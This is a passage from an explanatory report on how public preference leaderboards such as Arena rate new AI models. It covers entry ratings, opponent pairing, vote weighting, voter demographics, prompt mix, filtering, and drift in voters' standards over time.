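Centring the prior on recent entrants would be more accurate than centring it on the average of all listed models, because Arena's list goes back to 2023 and a leading model released in 2026 is far above that average. Centring it on the developer's previous model might be more accurate still, but then two identical models from different companies would get different scores. That fails the first test of fairness set out earlier, that a score shouldn't depend on who made the model.

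### Glicko and TrueSkill

Chess and video games face the same problem whenever a stranger joins. Glicko, which the statistician Mark Glickman devised for chess in the 1990s, extends Elo by giving each player a second number, the rating deviation (RD). This is the standard deviation of the system's belief about the player's strength. A newcomer starts at 1,500 with an RD of 350. After one game, the update is:

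new rating = old rating + q × g × (S − E) / (1/RD² + 1/d²)

new RD = 1 / √(1/RD² + 1/d²)

S and E are the actual and expected results, as in Elo, and q is ln(10)/400, or about 0.00576. The factor g is close to 1 when the opponent's rating is well established and smaller otherwise. The term 1/d², which equals q²g²E(1 − E), measures how much information the game provides.

Suppose a newcomer beats an established player who also has a rating of 1,500 but an RD of 50. For the newcomer's update, g is 0.988 and d is 352. The newcomer's rating rises by 175 points to 1,675, and its RD falls from 350 to 248. The loser drops by only 5 points, because the uncertainty in the newcomer's rating reduces g to 0.669 and the loser's own RD is already small. In ordinary Elo with K set to 32, both ratings would have moved by 16 points.

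For an even game against an opponent whose strength is known exactly, d is 347, the same constant as in the standard error formula for Arena scores. A starting rating of 1,500 with an RD of 350 therefore carries about as much weight as a single battle and soon has little effect on the model's score.

Glicko also increases a player's RD during long absences, which makes sense for people but not for a model whose weights never change.

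TrueSkill, which Microsoft Research developed for matching players on Xbox, also stores a mean and a standard deviation for each player. A newcomer starts with a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 8.33. TrueSkill leaderboards traditionally rank players by the mean minus three standard deviations, so a newcomer starts at zero and climbs as the standard deviation shrinks.

That rule would have changed Arena's top four on 22 November. Gemini 4 Carbon led Gemini 4 Argon by 7 points, but Argon had six times as many votes, so both would have stood at about 1,512. Muse Wonder would have passed Gemini 4 Neon. Ranking this way guards against lucky starts, but it also lowers a new model's rank just because it is new. Publishing the score with its margin gives readers the same information without that bias.

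### What TopCoder's newcomers show about entry ratings

TopCoder ran programming contests from 2001 to 2024 and started every newcomer at a rating of 1,200. In *An Elo-based Rating System for Topcoder Single Round Matches*, Batty (2026) examined 82,174 first appearances. Under TopCoder's own system, newcomers lost an average of 185 points in their first contest. Batty then rated the same contests with a version of Elo that also started everyone at 1,200, and newcomers gained an average of 55 points.

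The same entry rating was too high on one scale and too low on the other because it fell at a different point among the existing players' ratings. That position can also change over time. TopCoder's regulars improved and newcomers practised on old problems, so Batty's final system raises the entry rating by about 51 points a year, from 1,200 in 2001 to roughly 2,370 by 2024.

A fixed entry rating would go out of date on an arena that used Elo, because AI models improve from one release to the next. The error would also spread, because a strong newcomer that started with too low a rating would take too many points from its first opponents. Arena's Bradley–Terry fit avoids these problems because it has no entry rating. But choosing suitable opponents for a new model still requires a rough idea of its strength.

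### Finding a new model's level by binary search

*Inclusion Arena* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a preference arena that runs model comparisons inside ordinary AI apps. Its data cover 49 models and 501,003 comparisons, nearly all from an app for chatting with fictional characters. New models begin with placement matches, which use a binary search of the existing ranking. A new model first faces one from the middle of the ranking, and the result determines whether its next opponent is ranked higher or lower.

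With a ranked list of 49 models, the new model first plays a series of battles against the 25th. If it wins the series, it next plays the 13th, in the middle of the top half. If it loses, the search moves to the bottom half. The search ends when the new model wins about half its battles against an opponent, or when fewer than three models remain in the range. The starting score then comes from the last opponent's score and the new model's results against it. The search takes at most five or six series for a list of 49 models, and would take eight or nine for Arena's list of 427.

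Each series can send the search the wrong way because the better model can lose by chance. A model that is 50 points better than its opponent wins 57.1% of decisive battles. In a series of 100 battles, it has a 6% chance of losing the series and a 3% chance of tying. In a series of ten, each of those chances is 22%. Wang and colleagues used ten battles per series in a simulation, but they don't fix a number for the live platform.

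The search never goes back, but one wrong result does limited damage. If the new model narrowly loses to the 25th model by bad luck, it will probably beat everyone it meets in the bottom half and finish just below 25th. Its starting score will then be about 50 points too low, which later battles can correct. Even without a wrong result, the starting score is good enough for choosing opponents but far too imprecise for a public ranking, because its standard error is 35 points after 100 battles against one opponent and 110 points after ten.

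### Matching models with their neighbours

After placement, Inclusion Arena uses proximity sampling, which matches models only if their scores are within a set distance of each other. Among these matches, it favours pairs that have had few battles. Battles between models with similar scores are more informative, so a model needs three times as many battles against opponents 400 points away as against equals to reach the same precision.

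Wang and colleagues tested proximity sampling on 100 simulated models with scores spread over 1,000 points. Compared with random pairing, it reduced the sum of the scores' variances by 37% with 10,000 battles and by 32% with a million. A 37% reduction makes the typical margin of error about 21% narrower, and random pairing would need 59% more battles to match it.

The saving comes from avoiding lopsided battles, so it depends on how spread out the models' scores are. If all 100 models had been within 50 points of each other, the saving would have been almost zero.

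In another simulation, a maximum distance of about 150 points recovered the true scores best. But when Wang and colleagues replayed 1.09 million decisive votes from Chatbot Arena, proximity sampling needed a limit of about 250 points to do as well as Arena's own pairings. It did worse with small limits, especially early on.

Wang and colleagues attribute this to the chains of battles that link distant models. If the top and bottom models never meet and are connected only through ten pairs of neighbours, each with 1,000 battles, each link has a standard error of 11 points, and the estimated gap between top and bottom has a standard error of 35. A new model that plays only its closest rivals can be ranked accurately among them, but its distance from everyone else remains uncertain, so some battles against distant opponents are worthwhile.

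### Letting the uncertainty choose the pairs

LMSYS published a different rule in 2024. It picks each pair with a probability proportional to how much one more vote would narrow the confidence interval for that pair's win rate:

probability ∝ √(V/n) − √(V/(n + 1))

Here n is the number of battles the pair has already had, and V measures how variable its results are. If V is equal, a pair that has met ten times is about 930 times as likely to be chosen as one that has met 1,000 times. A new model therefore gets many battles without special treatment, and they become less frequent as it accumulates more of them.

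LMSYS tested the rule on simulated votes based on 213,576 real ones. Random pairing needed 6,800 votes to estimate the table of pairwise win rates to a given precision, while the active rule needed 4,400. But for the Bradley–Terry scores, which determine the ranking, random pairing needed only 5% more votes (17,200 against 16,400). The rule is designed to estimate win rates, so it assigns votes to any pair with few direct battles, including pairs whose order is already obvious from their battles with other models.

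Arena's current policy is to sample models nearly uniformly, but *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that sampling has not been equal between developers in practice. Arena also requires every battle to include at least one publicly available model, and at least 20% of battles to be between public models only.

Nearly uniform pairing loses little score precision if the 5% figure is right, but much more if Wang and colleagues' simulation is closer to Arena's situation. The two results come from different rules and sets of models, so they don't contradict each other. The number of battles a new model gets probably matters more than careful selection of its opponents. Doubling its battles narrows its margin of error by 29%, more than proximity sampling achieved in either test.

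### Two proposals for ranking from fewer votes

Inclusion Arena's placement matches stop after a set number of battles, even if the result is still unclear. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that continues each comparison until the evidence is strong enough. The method uses a sorting algorithm to choose which two models to compare next and a betting scheme to determine when to stop.

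The scheme keeps two imaginary accounts, one for bets on each model, and both start with 1 unit. If the bets are sized for a better model that wins 60% of the time, each win multiplies that model's account by 1.2 and each loss multiplies it by 0.8. The comparison ends when one account reaches 20 units. The weaker model's account has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, so the error rate is at most 5% even with a check after every vote. With well-chosen bets, a 50-point gap takes about 290 votes on average to settle.

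Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues also choose the prompts. A language model predicts which prompts will produce a clear preference, and the method uses those more often. It corrects for this so that the result still applies to the original mix of prompts. Poor predictions slow the comparison but don't raise the error rate. Across several datasets, the full method produced accurate rankings with about 7–22% of the total evaluation budget.

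That is a much larger saving than pairing alone achieved, but a public arena could use only part of the method. Visitors to Arena write their own prompts, so the platform can't pick the most revealing ones. The full method suits a developer or researcher who pays people to judge answers to a fixed set of prompts. The stopping rule could also work on a public arena, and would remove the main weakness of placement matches.

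A new model's votes become especially scarce when a leaderboard divides them into categories such as coding, mathematics and creative writing. Ranking each category separately leaves few votes in each, while pooling them all hides real differences. *Low Rank for Rank* (Li, Simchi-Levi and Sun, 2026) addresses both problems by assuming that a few underlying abilities, such as reasoning or following instructions, explain most of a model's results in every category. For thirty models in ten categories, separate rankings require 290 independent scores. If two underlying abilities are enough, the number falls to 74, which leaves more votes to estimate each one.

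On Arena data for thirty leading models and ten categories, this sharing made the top models in each category substantially easier to identify when votes were scarce. The method also sorts models into three groups: those certainly in the top few, those certainly outside the top few, and those that can't yet be placed from the available votes. Putting a new model in the third group avoids the false certainty of a precise rank.

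The method works less well for a new model with an unusual profile. If the model is excellent at legal questions and mediocre at everything else, the shared pattern will keep its legal score too low until it has enough legal votes. Li and colleagues' guarantees also assume that no pair of models is compared much less often than the others, which isn't true during a model's first weeks on a leaderboard.

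### Does reweighting make the choice of opponents irrelevant?

Arena claims in its policy that the scores "remain unbiased" however it sets the sampling probabilities, because the fit reweights votes. The method LMSYS described divides each vote's weight by the probability of choosing that pair of models. A pair that comes up ten times as often as another gets a tenth of the weight per vote, so both pairs have the same total influence. Arena changed the scheme in July 2025 and now weights battles in inverse proportion to how often they appear.

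We can test the claim on the invented models Oak, Ash and Elm. In the first version, their votes fit the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, so Elm scores 1,470 whether it plays mostly Oak or mostly Ash, with or without weights. When the formula holds, the choice of opponents affects only the precision of the score.

The second version, in which Elm beat Ash less often, doesn't fit the formula. The table keeps that version's win rates, fixes Oak at 1,400 and changes only how often Elm meets each opponent:

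| Elm's battles | Elm's score without weights | Elm's score with equal weight for each pair |
|---|---|---|
| 200 against Oak, 70 against Ash | 1,442 | 1,429 |
| 70 against Oak, 200 against Ash | 1,373 | 1,429 |

Without weights, whether Elm ranks above or below Oak depends only on the schedule. Weighting gives Elm the same score under both schedules, so Arena's claim holds in this example even though the Bradley–Terry formula fails.

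But "unbiased" here refers to LMSYS's definition of the true score, in which every pair meets equally often. Other definitions are also reasonable. Someone deciding between the five best models may want battles among the leaders to count more than battles against weak opponents. The true score under LMSYS's definition also changes when models join or leave, because the set of pairs changes. And if a new model never meets a retired one, weighting the other votes can't recover the result of that contest.

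Weighting also reduces precision, as Arena acknowledges. Suppose a new model has 1,000 votes, with 500 spread evenly over ten close rivals and 500 over 250 other models. If every pair has equal weight, the ten rivals together account for only 4% of the total weight. The 1,000 votes then give the same precision as about 540 equally weighted votes, and a ±21-point margin grows to about ±29. Giving every pair equal weight therefore discards much of the precision gained by steering a new model toward its closest rivals. Arena's nearly uniform sampling avoids most of this problem.

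### How far real votes depart from the formula

The worse the Bradley–Terry formula fits real votes, the more protection weighting needs to provide. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues tested the formula in *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026), using 1.8 million Arena votes for 129 models, cast between April 2023 and August 2024. The formula is a form of Luce's choice axiom, which states that the odds between two options don't depend on what else is available. Under the formula, A's results against B and B's results against C determine how often A should beat C.

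Economists and psychologists have known since the 1960s that scores can predict results poorly for near-copies. Two versions of one model share most of their strengths and faults, so voters compare them on the few details that differ, and a slightly improved version wins more often than the scores predict. A comparison between unrelated models depends more on taste, which pulls the result toward an even split.

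Bakshi and colleagues measured this with a multiplier on the gap between two scores, set to 1 for unrelated models. After dropping ties, they found multipliers of:

- 1.37 for versions of the same model
- 1.26 for different sizes of the same generation
- 1.12 for other models from the same company

When two versions of a model are 20 points apart, their head-to-head votes therefore look like those between unrelated models 27 points apart. For example, Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive battles against Llama 3 8B, while their results against shared opponents implied a win rate of 60.3%. Those win rates correspond to gaps of 105 and 73 points.

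A smaller set of votes from 2025 showed an effect in the same direction, with a multiplier of 1.24 for versions. The effect doesn't seem to come from the way new models enter the arena. It grew to a multiplier of 1.64 when Bakshi and colleagues excluded votes from each model's first four weeks, and unrelated models launched within two weeks of each other showed no sign of it. Its size depends on how ties are counted, and ties are more common between related models. When ties count as half a win for each side, the multiplier for versions falls to 1.19.

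Scheduling too many of a new model's battles against its predecessor can distort its score. A model that is really 20 points better than its predecessor will appear 27 points better if it plays no other opponents. If only a tenth of its battles are against the predecessor, the error is less than a point.

About 89% of Arena votes in the 2024 data were on battles between unrelated models, as in the second case. Correcting for family ties barely changed the leaderboard. Models moved 2.2 points on average and 8 at most, and the new ranking had a correlation of 0.9999 with the old one. In the 2025 data, correcting for similarity between models' answers moved some models by up to 21 points, mostly those whose answers were unlike other models' answers. A 21-point shift is larger than most of the gaps in the current top ten, and a new model with an unusual style is the most likely to be affected.

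The formula can also fail for reasons other than family ties. In the 2024 data, the variance in results between pairs was 1.7 times what chance alone would produce. In the 2025 data, it was 1.13 times, close to the 1 that a perfect fit would give.

The bias matters most to someone asking whether a new version is better than the old one. Bakshi and colleagues estimate from simulations that about 260 direct battles between two related models are enough to measure their win rate to within 3 percentage points. Votes against other opponents leave an error of about 2.5 points, no matter how many votes are collected. Developers testing several private variants of a model on Arena can't compare them directly, because Arena never pairs unreleased models with each other. They have to infer which variant is better from battles with public models, which make the odds between variants look closer to even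 than they are.

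## Who votes, on which prompts, and how does that mix shape a new model's score?

Choosing opponents carefully makes a new model's score more precise, but the score still depends on who voted and what they asked. A model's chance of winning may differ between a programmer fixing a bug and a student planning an essay, and its score is an average over all such battles. Two arenas with different visitors can therefore rank the same two models in opposite orders, and each ranking can be accurate for that arena's visitors.

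Suppose the invented new model Elm now wins 60% of its battles against Oak on coding prompts and 48% on everything else. If c is the share of coding prompts, Elm's overall share of wins is:

0.60c + 0.48(1 − c) = 0.48 + 0.12c

Elm ranks above Oak once more than one prompt in six is about coding:

| Share of coding prompts | Elm's share of wins | Elm's lead over Oak |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 48.0% | −14 points |
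| 12.4% | 49.5% | −4 points |
| 25.8% | 51.1% | +8 points |
| 50% | 54.0% | +28 points |

The two middle rows use real coding shares. The 12.4% comes from Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), which describes a rival preference arena. The 25.8% is Arena's share in mid-2025, according to LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*. The companies classify prompts differently, which may explain part of the gap. More votes would narrow the intervals, but the two shares would still give different answers about which model is better.

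### What people ask

Besides coding, LMArena classed 37.3% of prompts as hard, 21.0% as instruction following, 11.7% as creative writing and 6.9% as mathematics. A prompt can belong to several categories. The prompts were in more than 100 languages, and slightly more than half were in English.

These shares depend on the language model that sorts the prompts. When LMArena replaced its classifier, the share of instruction-following prompts fell sharply. In a test against labels from four larger models, 57% of the prompts that the old classifier put in this category belonged there, compared with 89% for the new one. But the new classifier missed more of the prompts that did belong (30%, up from 11%). A model's score in a category can therefore change because the category has changed. In October 2025, Arena also removed prompts that only looked like code from the coding category, and applied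 the new rule to old votes.

### Who the voters are

Sacra's *Arena owns model feedback loop* puts Arena's audience at 10 million monthly visitors by June 2026, but little is public about who they are. LMArena's description of its public set of 140,000 conversations lists fields for the conversation, vote and prompt type, but none for the voter's age, country or job. Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025) describes the voters on other platforms as mostly tech enthusiasts. Arena's large share of coding prompts is consistent with that description but doesn't prove that it applies to Arena's voters.

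Scale AI knows more about its voters because it verifies them and allows each person only one account. They are unpaid but get free access to leading models. They are far from a cross-section of the public. Their median age is 31, and only 7.4% are 55 or older. About 89% have a college degree, and 57% have an advanced or professional one. Asia accounts for 32% of them, North America for 25% and Europe for 20%.

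Scale AI also has its voters' job titles. Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026) used these in *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage* to test whether profession affects which models people prefer. They fitted a Bradley–Terry model to votes on 108,176 prompts, then let each model's strength vary between 12 groups of professions. If profession made no difference, their test statistic would be about 209. It was 393, and still 305 after they accounted for prompt topic. So roughly half the excess over 209 seems to come from people in different jobs asking about different things, and the rest from people in different jobs judging answers on the same topic differently.

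For example, software engineers rated all four Claude 4.5 models in the comparison higher on coding tasks than other voters did. The test shows that such differences are unlikely to be due to chance, but doesn't measure how large they are. It may also overstate the evidence if it treats several votes from one person as independent.

### Recruiting a balanced crowd

For the HUMAINE study, reported in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited 23,404 voters in the United States and the United Kingdom, balancing the sample across 22 demographic groups defined by age, ethnicity and politics. They recruited participants through Prolific, the research-recruitment company where all three work, and paid them £9 an hour. Each participant picked a topic, sent the same messages to two unnamed models for at least three turns, and then chose an overall winner or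 a tie.

Petrova and colleagues estimate a general strength for each of the 28 models, plus an adjustment for each demographic group. They then weight the adjustments by each group's share of the census population, a method called post-stratification. If people over 55 made up 40% of adults but only 20% of voters, their adjustment would still get 40% of the weight.

Rankings varied most with voters' age. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18–34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. Among Britons, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which ranked first overall, did better with older voters than with younger ones.

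Each demographic group made 1,848 to 2,636 comparisons, or roughly 130 to 190 per model, so some of this movement must be chance. But chance should affect the age, political and ethnic groups to a similar degree, so the larger shift for age is probably real.

An update, Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, appears to contradict this. By June 2026 it covered 51 models and 23,707 people, and it found that age, country, education and ethnicity together explain only about 1% of the differences in how individuals judge answers. Yet DeepSeek's models and Qwen's flagship ranked three to four places higher in the United States than in the United Kingdom, and Claude Opus and OpenAI's GPT chat models ranked three to four places lower.

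Both findings can be true because neighboring models on a leaderboard are so evenly matched. Winning one more battle in every hundred raises a model's score by about 7 points. On Arena's text leaderboard of 22 November, 7 extra points would have moved Claude Opus 4.7 from tenth place to fifth. So a difference between countries can reorder the leaderboard even if it doesn't help predict one person's vote.

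Arena would need to know its voters' ages and countries to make the same correction. Even then, the weights would remove only the part of the disagreement that demographics explain. Prolific is now testing whether psychological measures explain more of it.

### Votes from ordinary chats

Arena changed its mix of voters and prompts on 12 May 2026, when it began counting votes from the 10% of ordinary chats that it converts into battles. Arena draws both models at random, so the model the visitor was talking to may not be one of them. After the vote, the chat continues as before, according to a help page by Arena (2026).

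Over the following month, Arena also gradually added the votes it had collected from March to May. A model's score could therefore change in June because of votes cast in March.

The new votes narrow confidence intervals sooner, which helps new models most. People also cast them partway through a real task, when the models have earlier messages to work from. According to Arena, these prompts tend to be longer and harder, and more of them involve coding or detailed instructions. In the earlier example, raising the coding share from 25% to 30% would add about 4 points to Elm's lead over Oak, even if neither model changed.

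On the text, vision, search and document leaderboards, Arena corrects for visitors' bias toward the left-hand answer and toward models from the same company as the earlier turns. It does this by adding a feature for each bias to the Bradley–Terry regression. In Arena points, such a regression treats the left model's lead as:

s_left − s_right + b × D + c × (O_left − O_right)

D is 1 if the battle came from an ordinary chat and 0 otherwise. O is 1 for a model from the company whose model answered the earlier turns and 0 for any other. The regression estimates b and c from the votes along with the models' strengths, so the published scores exclude both advantages.

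If c is 20 points, a new model exactly as good as its opponent would win 52.9% of its battles in chats that began with one of its own company's models. Without the correction, every new release from a company whose models are popular for everyday chat would gain an advantage. The left-hand bias threatens the ranking less, because each model should appear on the left about half the time if Arena assigns sides at random.

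A single value of c may not suit every company, though. In 2025, LMArena saw a related pattern in sessions where visitors kept chatting after a vote and a new pair of models took over the conversation. Gemini models won less often in these later battles, but the drop was smaller when the previous winning answer also came from a Gemini model. OpenAI's models showed no consistent pattern of this kind. If that difference persists, an average correction would take too little from Google's models and too much from OpenAI's.

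The two features also don't undo the change in the prompts. A model released after May gets all its votes under the new mix, while one that left the site before March has none from converted chats. Discarding skipped votes may also make the gaps between models look larger, because some visitors who skip would probably have voted for a tie in an ordinary battle.

Scale AI collects all its votes during chats, but one of the two answers always comes from the model the visitor is already using. Scale AI's regression includes a term for that model's advantage.

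### New models whose scores Arena recomputed

OpenAI's image generator gpt-image-2 entered the text-to-image leaderboard on 21 April 2026 with 1,512 points, which Arena (2026) announced as a 242-point lead over the other top models. On 5 May, Arena updated the model's image scores to reflect "performance across Arena's full user base" and said that scores stabilise as more of the public uses a model. This wording implies that the first score came from only some of Arena's users, but Arena didn't say which ones.

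Arena gave no reason in the case of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The model launched on 9 June and joined several leaderboards the next day. By 11 June, it had 1,665 points for coding, 98 more than the previous leader, according to Doroshenko (2026) in *AI Benchmark Digest*. Digital Applied (2026) reported that it became unavailable on 12 June because of US export-control requirements. Arena (2026) announced the model's return on 1 July.

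On 12 July, Arena recomputed Fable 5's scores for coding, vision, documents and search using only votes cast since 1 July. The cut-off matches the date of the model's return, so Arena may have wanted to exclude an earlier version or an unusual mix of early voters. Arena didn't include the text leaderboard in that announcement, so Fable 5's text score may still have included votes from June.

Replacing early votes is reasonable if they came from a narrow group or a different version of the model. But Arena's changelog entries for the two models don't give the old or new scores, so readers can't see how much replacing the votes changed them.

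### Which votes Arena removes

Arena also shapes the mix by filtering votes, limiting those from the most common 0.5% of prompts. Without this limit, a new model that answered one popular riddle well could collect many wins for a single skill. Arena identifies repeated prompts by their hashes, short codes computed from the text, so a reworded copy may be counted as a new prompt.

To find the conversations in which visitors try to identify a hidden model, Arena uses a language model as a classifier.

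In September 2025, Arena began removing votes from people with statistically anomalous voting patterns, aiming to exclude those who vote arbitrarily. Arena hasn't explained the test in its changelog, so outsiders can't check whether it also excludes some people with sincere but unusual tastes.

A popular new model can change the prompts on other leaderboards too. In August 2025, Google's image model "nano-banana" drew many visitors who wanted to make pictures. Some of their requests went to the vision arena, where models could answer questions about images but not generate them. Arena removed the battles with these requests from the vision scores and soon added a similar filter to the text leaderboard.

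In January 2026, Arena began applying its filters more consistently. Rankings changed little overall, but Arena warned that scores could fluctuate more for models and leaderboards with fewer votes.

### One ranking or many?

Separate rankings by type of prompt let readers choose the mix that matters to them. Arena's Expert category, which it launched in November 2025, contains the 5.5% of prompts with the deepest reasoning and most specific demands. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* shows how much this choice can matter:

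| Model | General score | Expert score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1,460 | 1,545 |
| Grok 4.1 | 1,465 | 1,440 |

Grok scored 5 points higher than Opus on general prompts and 105 points lower on Expert prompts. By the Bradley–Terry formula, Opus would win 49.3% of general battles against Grok and 64.7% of Expert battles. If the general score covers all prompts, including the Expert ones, the two models would have equal general scores once Expert prompts made up about 10% of the total instead of 5.5%.

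Across 139 models, LMArena found that thinking models, which work through a problem before they answer, gained a median of 15 points on Expert prompts, while the others lost a median of 9. An overall leaderboard with few difficult prompts therefore rates a new thinking model lower than a specialist might.

Prompt length can also change how models rank. Using about 55,000 older Arena votes, Avelar Menendez and colleagues found that the estimated ranking of five models changed as prompts grew longer. The ranges of possible ranks also widened, until the order of several models was unclear.

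Scores in narrow categories are less precise because they are based on fewer votes. If 5.5% of Gemini 4 Neon's 5,555 votes in November were on Expert prompts, its Expert score was based on about 306 votes and would have a margin of about ±38 points, compared with ±9 overall. A gap as large as the one between Opus and Grok would still be visible, but most differences between leading models would not.

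Arena also ranks models for eight occupational fields, such as law and medicine. It classifies the prompts, not the people who write them, so a patient's question can count toward the medical ranking as much as a doctor's. Gu and colleagues found that health professionals asked a disproportionate share of the questions about surgery, while other people asked most of the questions about sleep and fitness.

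Sorting prompts by type also can't reveal every disagreement between people. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with six models, A to F. In one population, 60% of people rank them in alphabetical order and 40% in reverse. In another, ten equal groups rank the models in ten different ways, and everyone's favourite is A, B or C. Both populations produce the same votes, with each model beating every later one in the alphabet 60% of the time.

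A Bradley–Terry fit therefore puts A, B and C at the top in both cases. In the first population, 40% of people find only their three least favourite models in the top three, while in the second, everyone finds their favourite there. If F were a new model, its last place would not show that 40% of people in the first population prefer it to every other model.

Haghtalab and colleagues propose a rule for such cases, called local stability, under which no more than 1/k of users should prefer any one model outside the top k to all k models in it. Model F breaks this rule in the first population because 40% of users, more than a third, prefer it to all of the top three. In a simulation based on Arena data, which treated each of 20 prompt categories as a group of like-minded users, the Bradley–Terry ranking broke the rule for the top four or five models when users within a group mostly agreed,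 but never broke it when their tastes varied widely.

The alternative ranking followed the rule throughout the simulation, but it needs several carefully chosen comparisons from each person. That would be hard to arrange on a public site. On Scale AI's arena, for example, about 60% of voters take part in three battles or fewer.

Arena's weights correct for some models appearing more often than others, but not for some kinds of people or prompts appearing more often, so frequent visitors and people with the most common kinds of request have the most influence. The overall ranking is still useful for choosing one model for a group of users like Arena's, but a hospital or law firm would do better with its own prompts and voters.

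Arena already labels prompts by category, so it could also calculate scores for a fixed mix of them. Every model would then be scored on the same mix, but the confidence intervals would be wider where a category has few votes. With coding fixed at 20% of the mix, Elm would lead Oak by about 3 points regardless of what visitors asked that month, though Arena would have to justify choosing 20%.

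## Can a score earned this month be compared with one earned last year?

The meaning of a score or a vote can drift even when the model itself stays the same. Fixing the mix of prompts would deal with only one of four causes of this drift. Voters can also become harder to please, rival models can join or leave the leaderboard, and the zero point of the scale can move.

Two scores on today's leaderboard come from the same fit, so they share a zero point even if the votes behind them are two years apart. A score copied from last year's leaderboard comes from a different fit and may not even have the same zero point.

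### The zero point

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences between scores, so whoever runs the fit has to choose where the scale starts, and any choice is valid. When LMSYS rated the two versions of GPT-4 separately, the June 2023 version scored 1,152. Chen and colleagues later refitted Arena votes for their study of voters' standards and set the same model's score to exactly 1,000.

One option is to hold the average score constant, as *The self-justifying Elo rating system* (Langholf, 2018) does in a variant of Elo. Adding strong models then lowers the scores of all the others. If Arena added 27 models to a list of 400 and the new models averaged 180 points more than the rest, every score would have to fall by 11 points. Another option is to fix a single model's score, as Chen and colleagues did. Adding models then doesn't shift the scale, but any error in the fixed model's results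 shifts all the other scores.

LMArena doesn't specify in its introduction to Arena-Rank which rule the package follows. In LMArena's sample run on public votes, Gemini 2.5 Pro comes first with 1,124 points. Gemini 4 Carbon had 403 more points on the live leaderboard in November 2026, but we can't read that difference as progress because the two fits may use different baselines.

Comparing the differences between models' scores corrects for shifts in the scale. For example, when GPT-6 Astra lost 33 points on the web-development board in autumn 2026, Kimi K3 and a version of Qwen 3.8 Max also lost points. Astra fell by about 20 points relative to them. If those two models didn't change, the rest of its loss came from a shift in the scale.

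### Did voters become harder to please?

Voters in a battle can make only one absolute judgement, by pressing "both are bad" when neither answer is good enough. Chen and colleagues used these votes to test whether voters' standards rise as AI improves. They needed models that stayed the same, so from the 129 in a public Arena log they kept 33 dated versions and 73 models with published weights, and excluded 23 names that could point to a changing model. This left 1,260,967 blind votes on 2,231 pairs, cast between May 2023 and August 2024.

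Their regression gives each pair of models its own baseline and measures only how votes on the same two models change from month to month:

| Measure | Average | Change per month, whole period | Change per month, 2024 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Both are bad" | 17.1% | +1.71 points | +1.91 points |
| Tie | 19.0% | −0.09 points | +0.05 points |
| One answer wins | 63.9% | −1.62 points | −1.96 points |
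| Stronger model's share of decisive votes | 66.7% | +0.13 points | 0.00 points |

Voters increasingly rejected both answers, but when they chose one, they picked the stronger model about as often as before. The rise also appears without a regression, in the fourteen model pairs that had at least 50 votes in each of two periods, mid-to-late 2023 and February–August 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes rose in every pair, and from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

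The table's estimate of zero change in relative judgements is less precise than it looks. The 95% interval includes a rise or fall of up to 1.9 percentage points in the stronger model's share between January and mid-August 2024. For a typical pair, that is equivalent to the gap between their scores changing by about 15 points in either direction, which is more than the difference between many neighbouring models on today's leaderboard.

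Voters' relative judgements also changed in 2023. The stronger model's share of the vote fell by 9.4 percentage points in the first months, then stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below its May 2023 level. A fall from 72% to 67%, for example, narrows a rating gap from 164 points to 123. But the early figures come from few votes on a small set of models, and 92% of the votes in the study date from 2024.

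### The same people, or different people?

Votes may have become harsher because harsher people joined the site. To test this, Chen and colleagues tracked individual voters using identifiers derived from their network addresses. Among 24,508 identifiers seen over at least a month, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.90 percentage points a month. It rose by 2.30 points when they compared votes cast more than a month apart by the same identifier on the same pair, though that estimate comes from only 11,642 votes.

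Newcomers also arrived with higher standards. Chen and colleagues looked only at each identifier's first recorded vote and found a rise of 1.25 points for each month later the person arrived. A changing crowd therefore explains at most part of the trend. However, the evidence on individuals is weakened because several people in an office or household can share a network address.

Harder prompts, the most obvious rival explanation, don't seem to explain the monthly rise. It was still 1.63 points after controlling for language, code, mathematics and seven measures of difficulty, and 1.30 points for easy English prompts in single-turn conversations. Changes to the website don't seem to explain it either. Chen and colleagues identified 56 changes to the battle page, and between those changes the share still rose by 1.03 points a month.

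Given these checks, voters have probably changed, but the log contains no prompt text, so prompts may have become harder in ways that the difficulty measures miss. Voters may also be demanding more or have become better at spotting faults, and there is no way to tell which from the votes.

The change seems to come from long experience, since meeting a strong model in one battle didn't make people harsher in the next. Across the whole site, models improved about as fast as voters' standards rose. Voters rejected both answers in 19.4% of battles in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024, even though a typical August 2024 model would have scored about 78% against a typical May 2023 model.

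The data end in August 2024, so they don't show whether standards kept rising over the next two years.

### Do more "both are bad" votes narrow the gaps?

The answer depends on how the fit counts them. Chen and colleagues treat "both are bad" like an ordinary tie, as half a win for each model. If the stronger model wins a share w of the decisive votes, and ties of both kinds make up a share t of all votes, its expected result is:

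S = ½ + (1 − t)(w − ½)

The gap between the scores is then 400 × log₁₀(S/(1 − S)). As t rises, S moves toward one half and the gap narrows, even if w never changes.

Take a pair in which the stronger model wins two-thirds of decisive votes and 19% of all votes are ordinary ties. The table shows what happens when "both are bad" rises from 15.5% to 23.3%, as it did in the fourteen pairs:

| How the fit treats "both are bad" | Gap at 15.5% | Gap at 23.3% |
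|---|---|---|
| Half a win for each model | 77 points | 68 points |
| Left out, with ordinary ties kept | 92 points | 89 points |
| Left out, along with ordinary ties | 120 points | 120 points |

Counting the tied votes as half-wins therefore shrinks this gap by about 12%, even though voters who chose an answer were just as likely to choose the stronger model. Leaving the tied votes out nearly removes the effect. Ties narrow the gaps on Arena's own text leaderboard in the same way.

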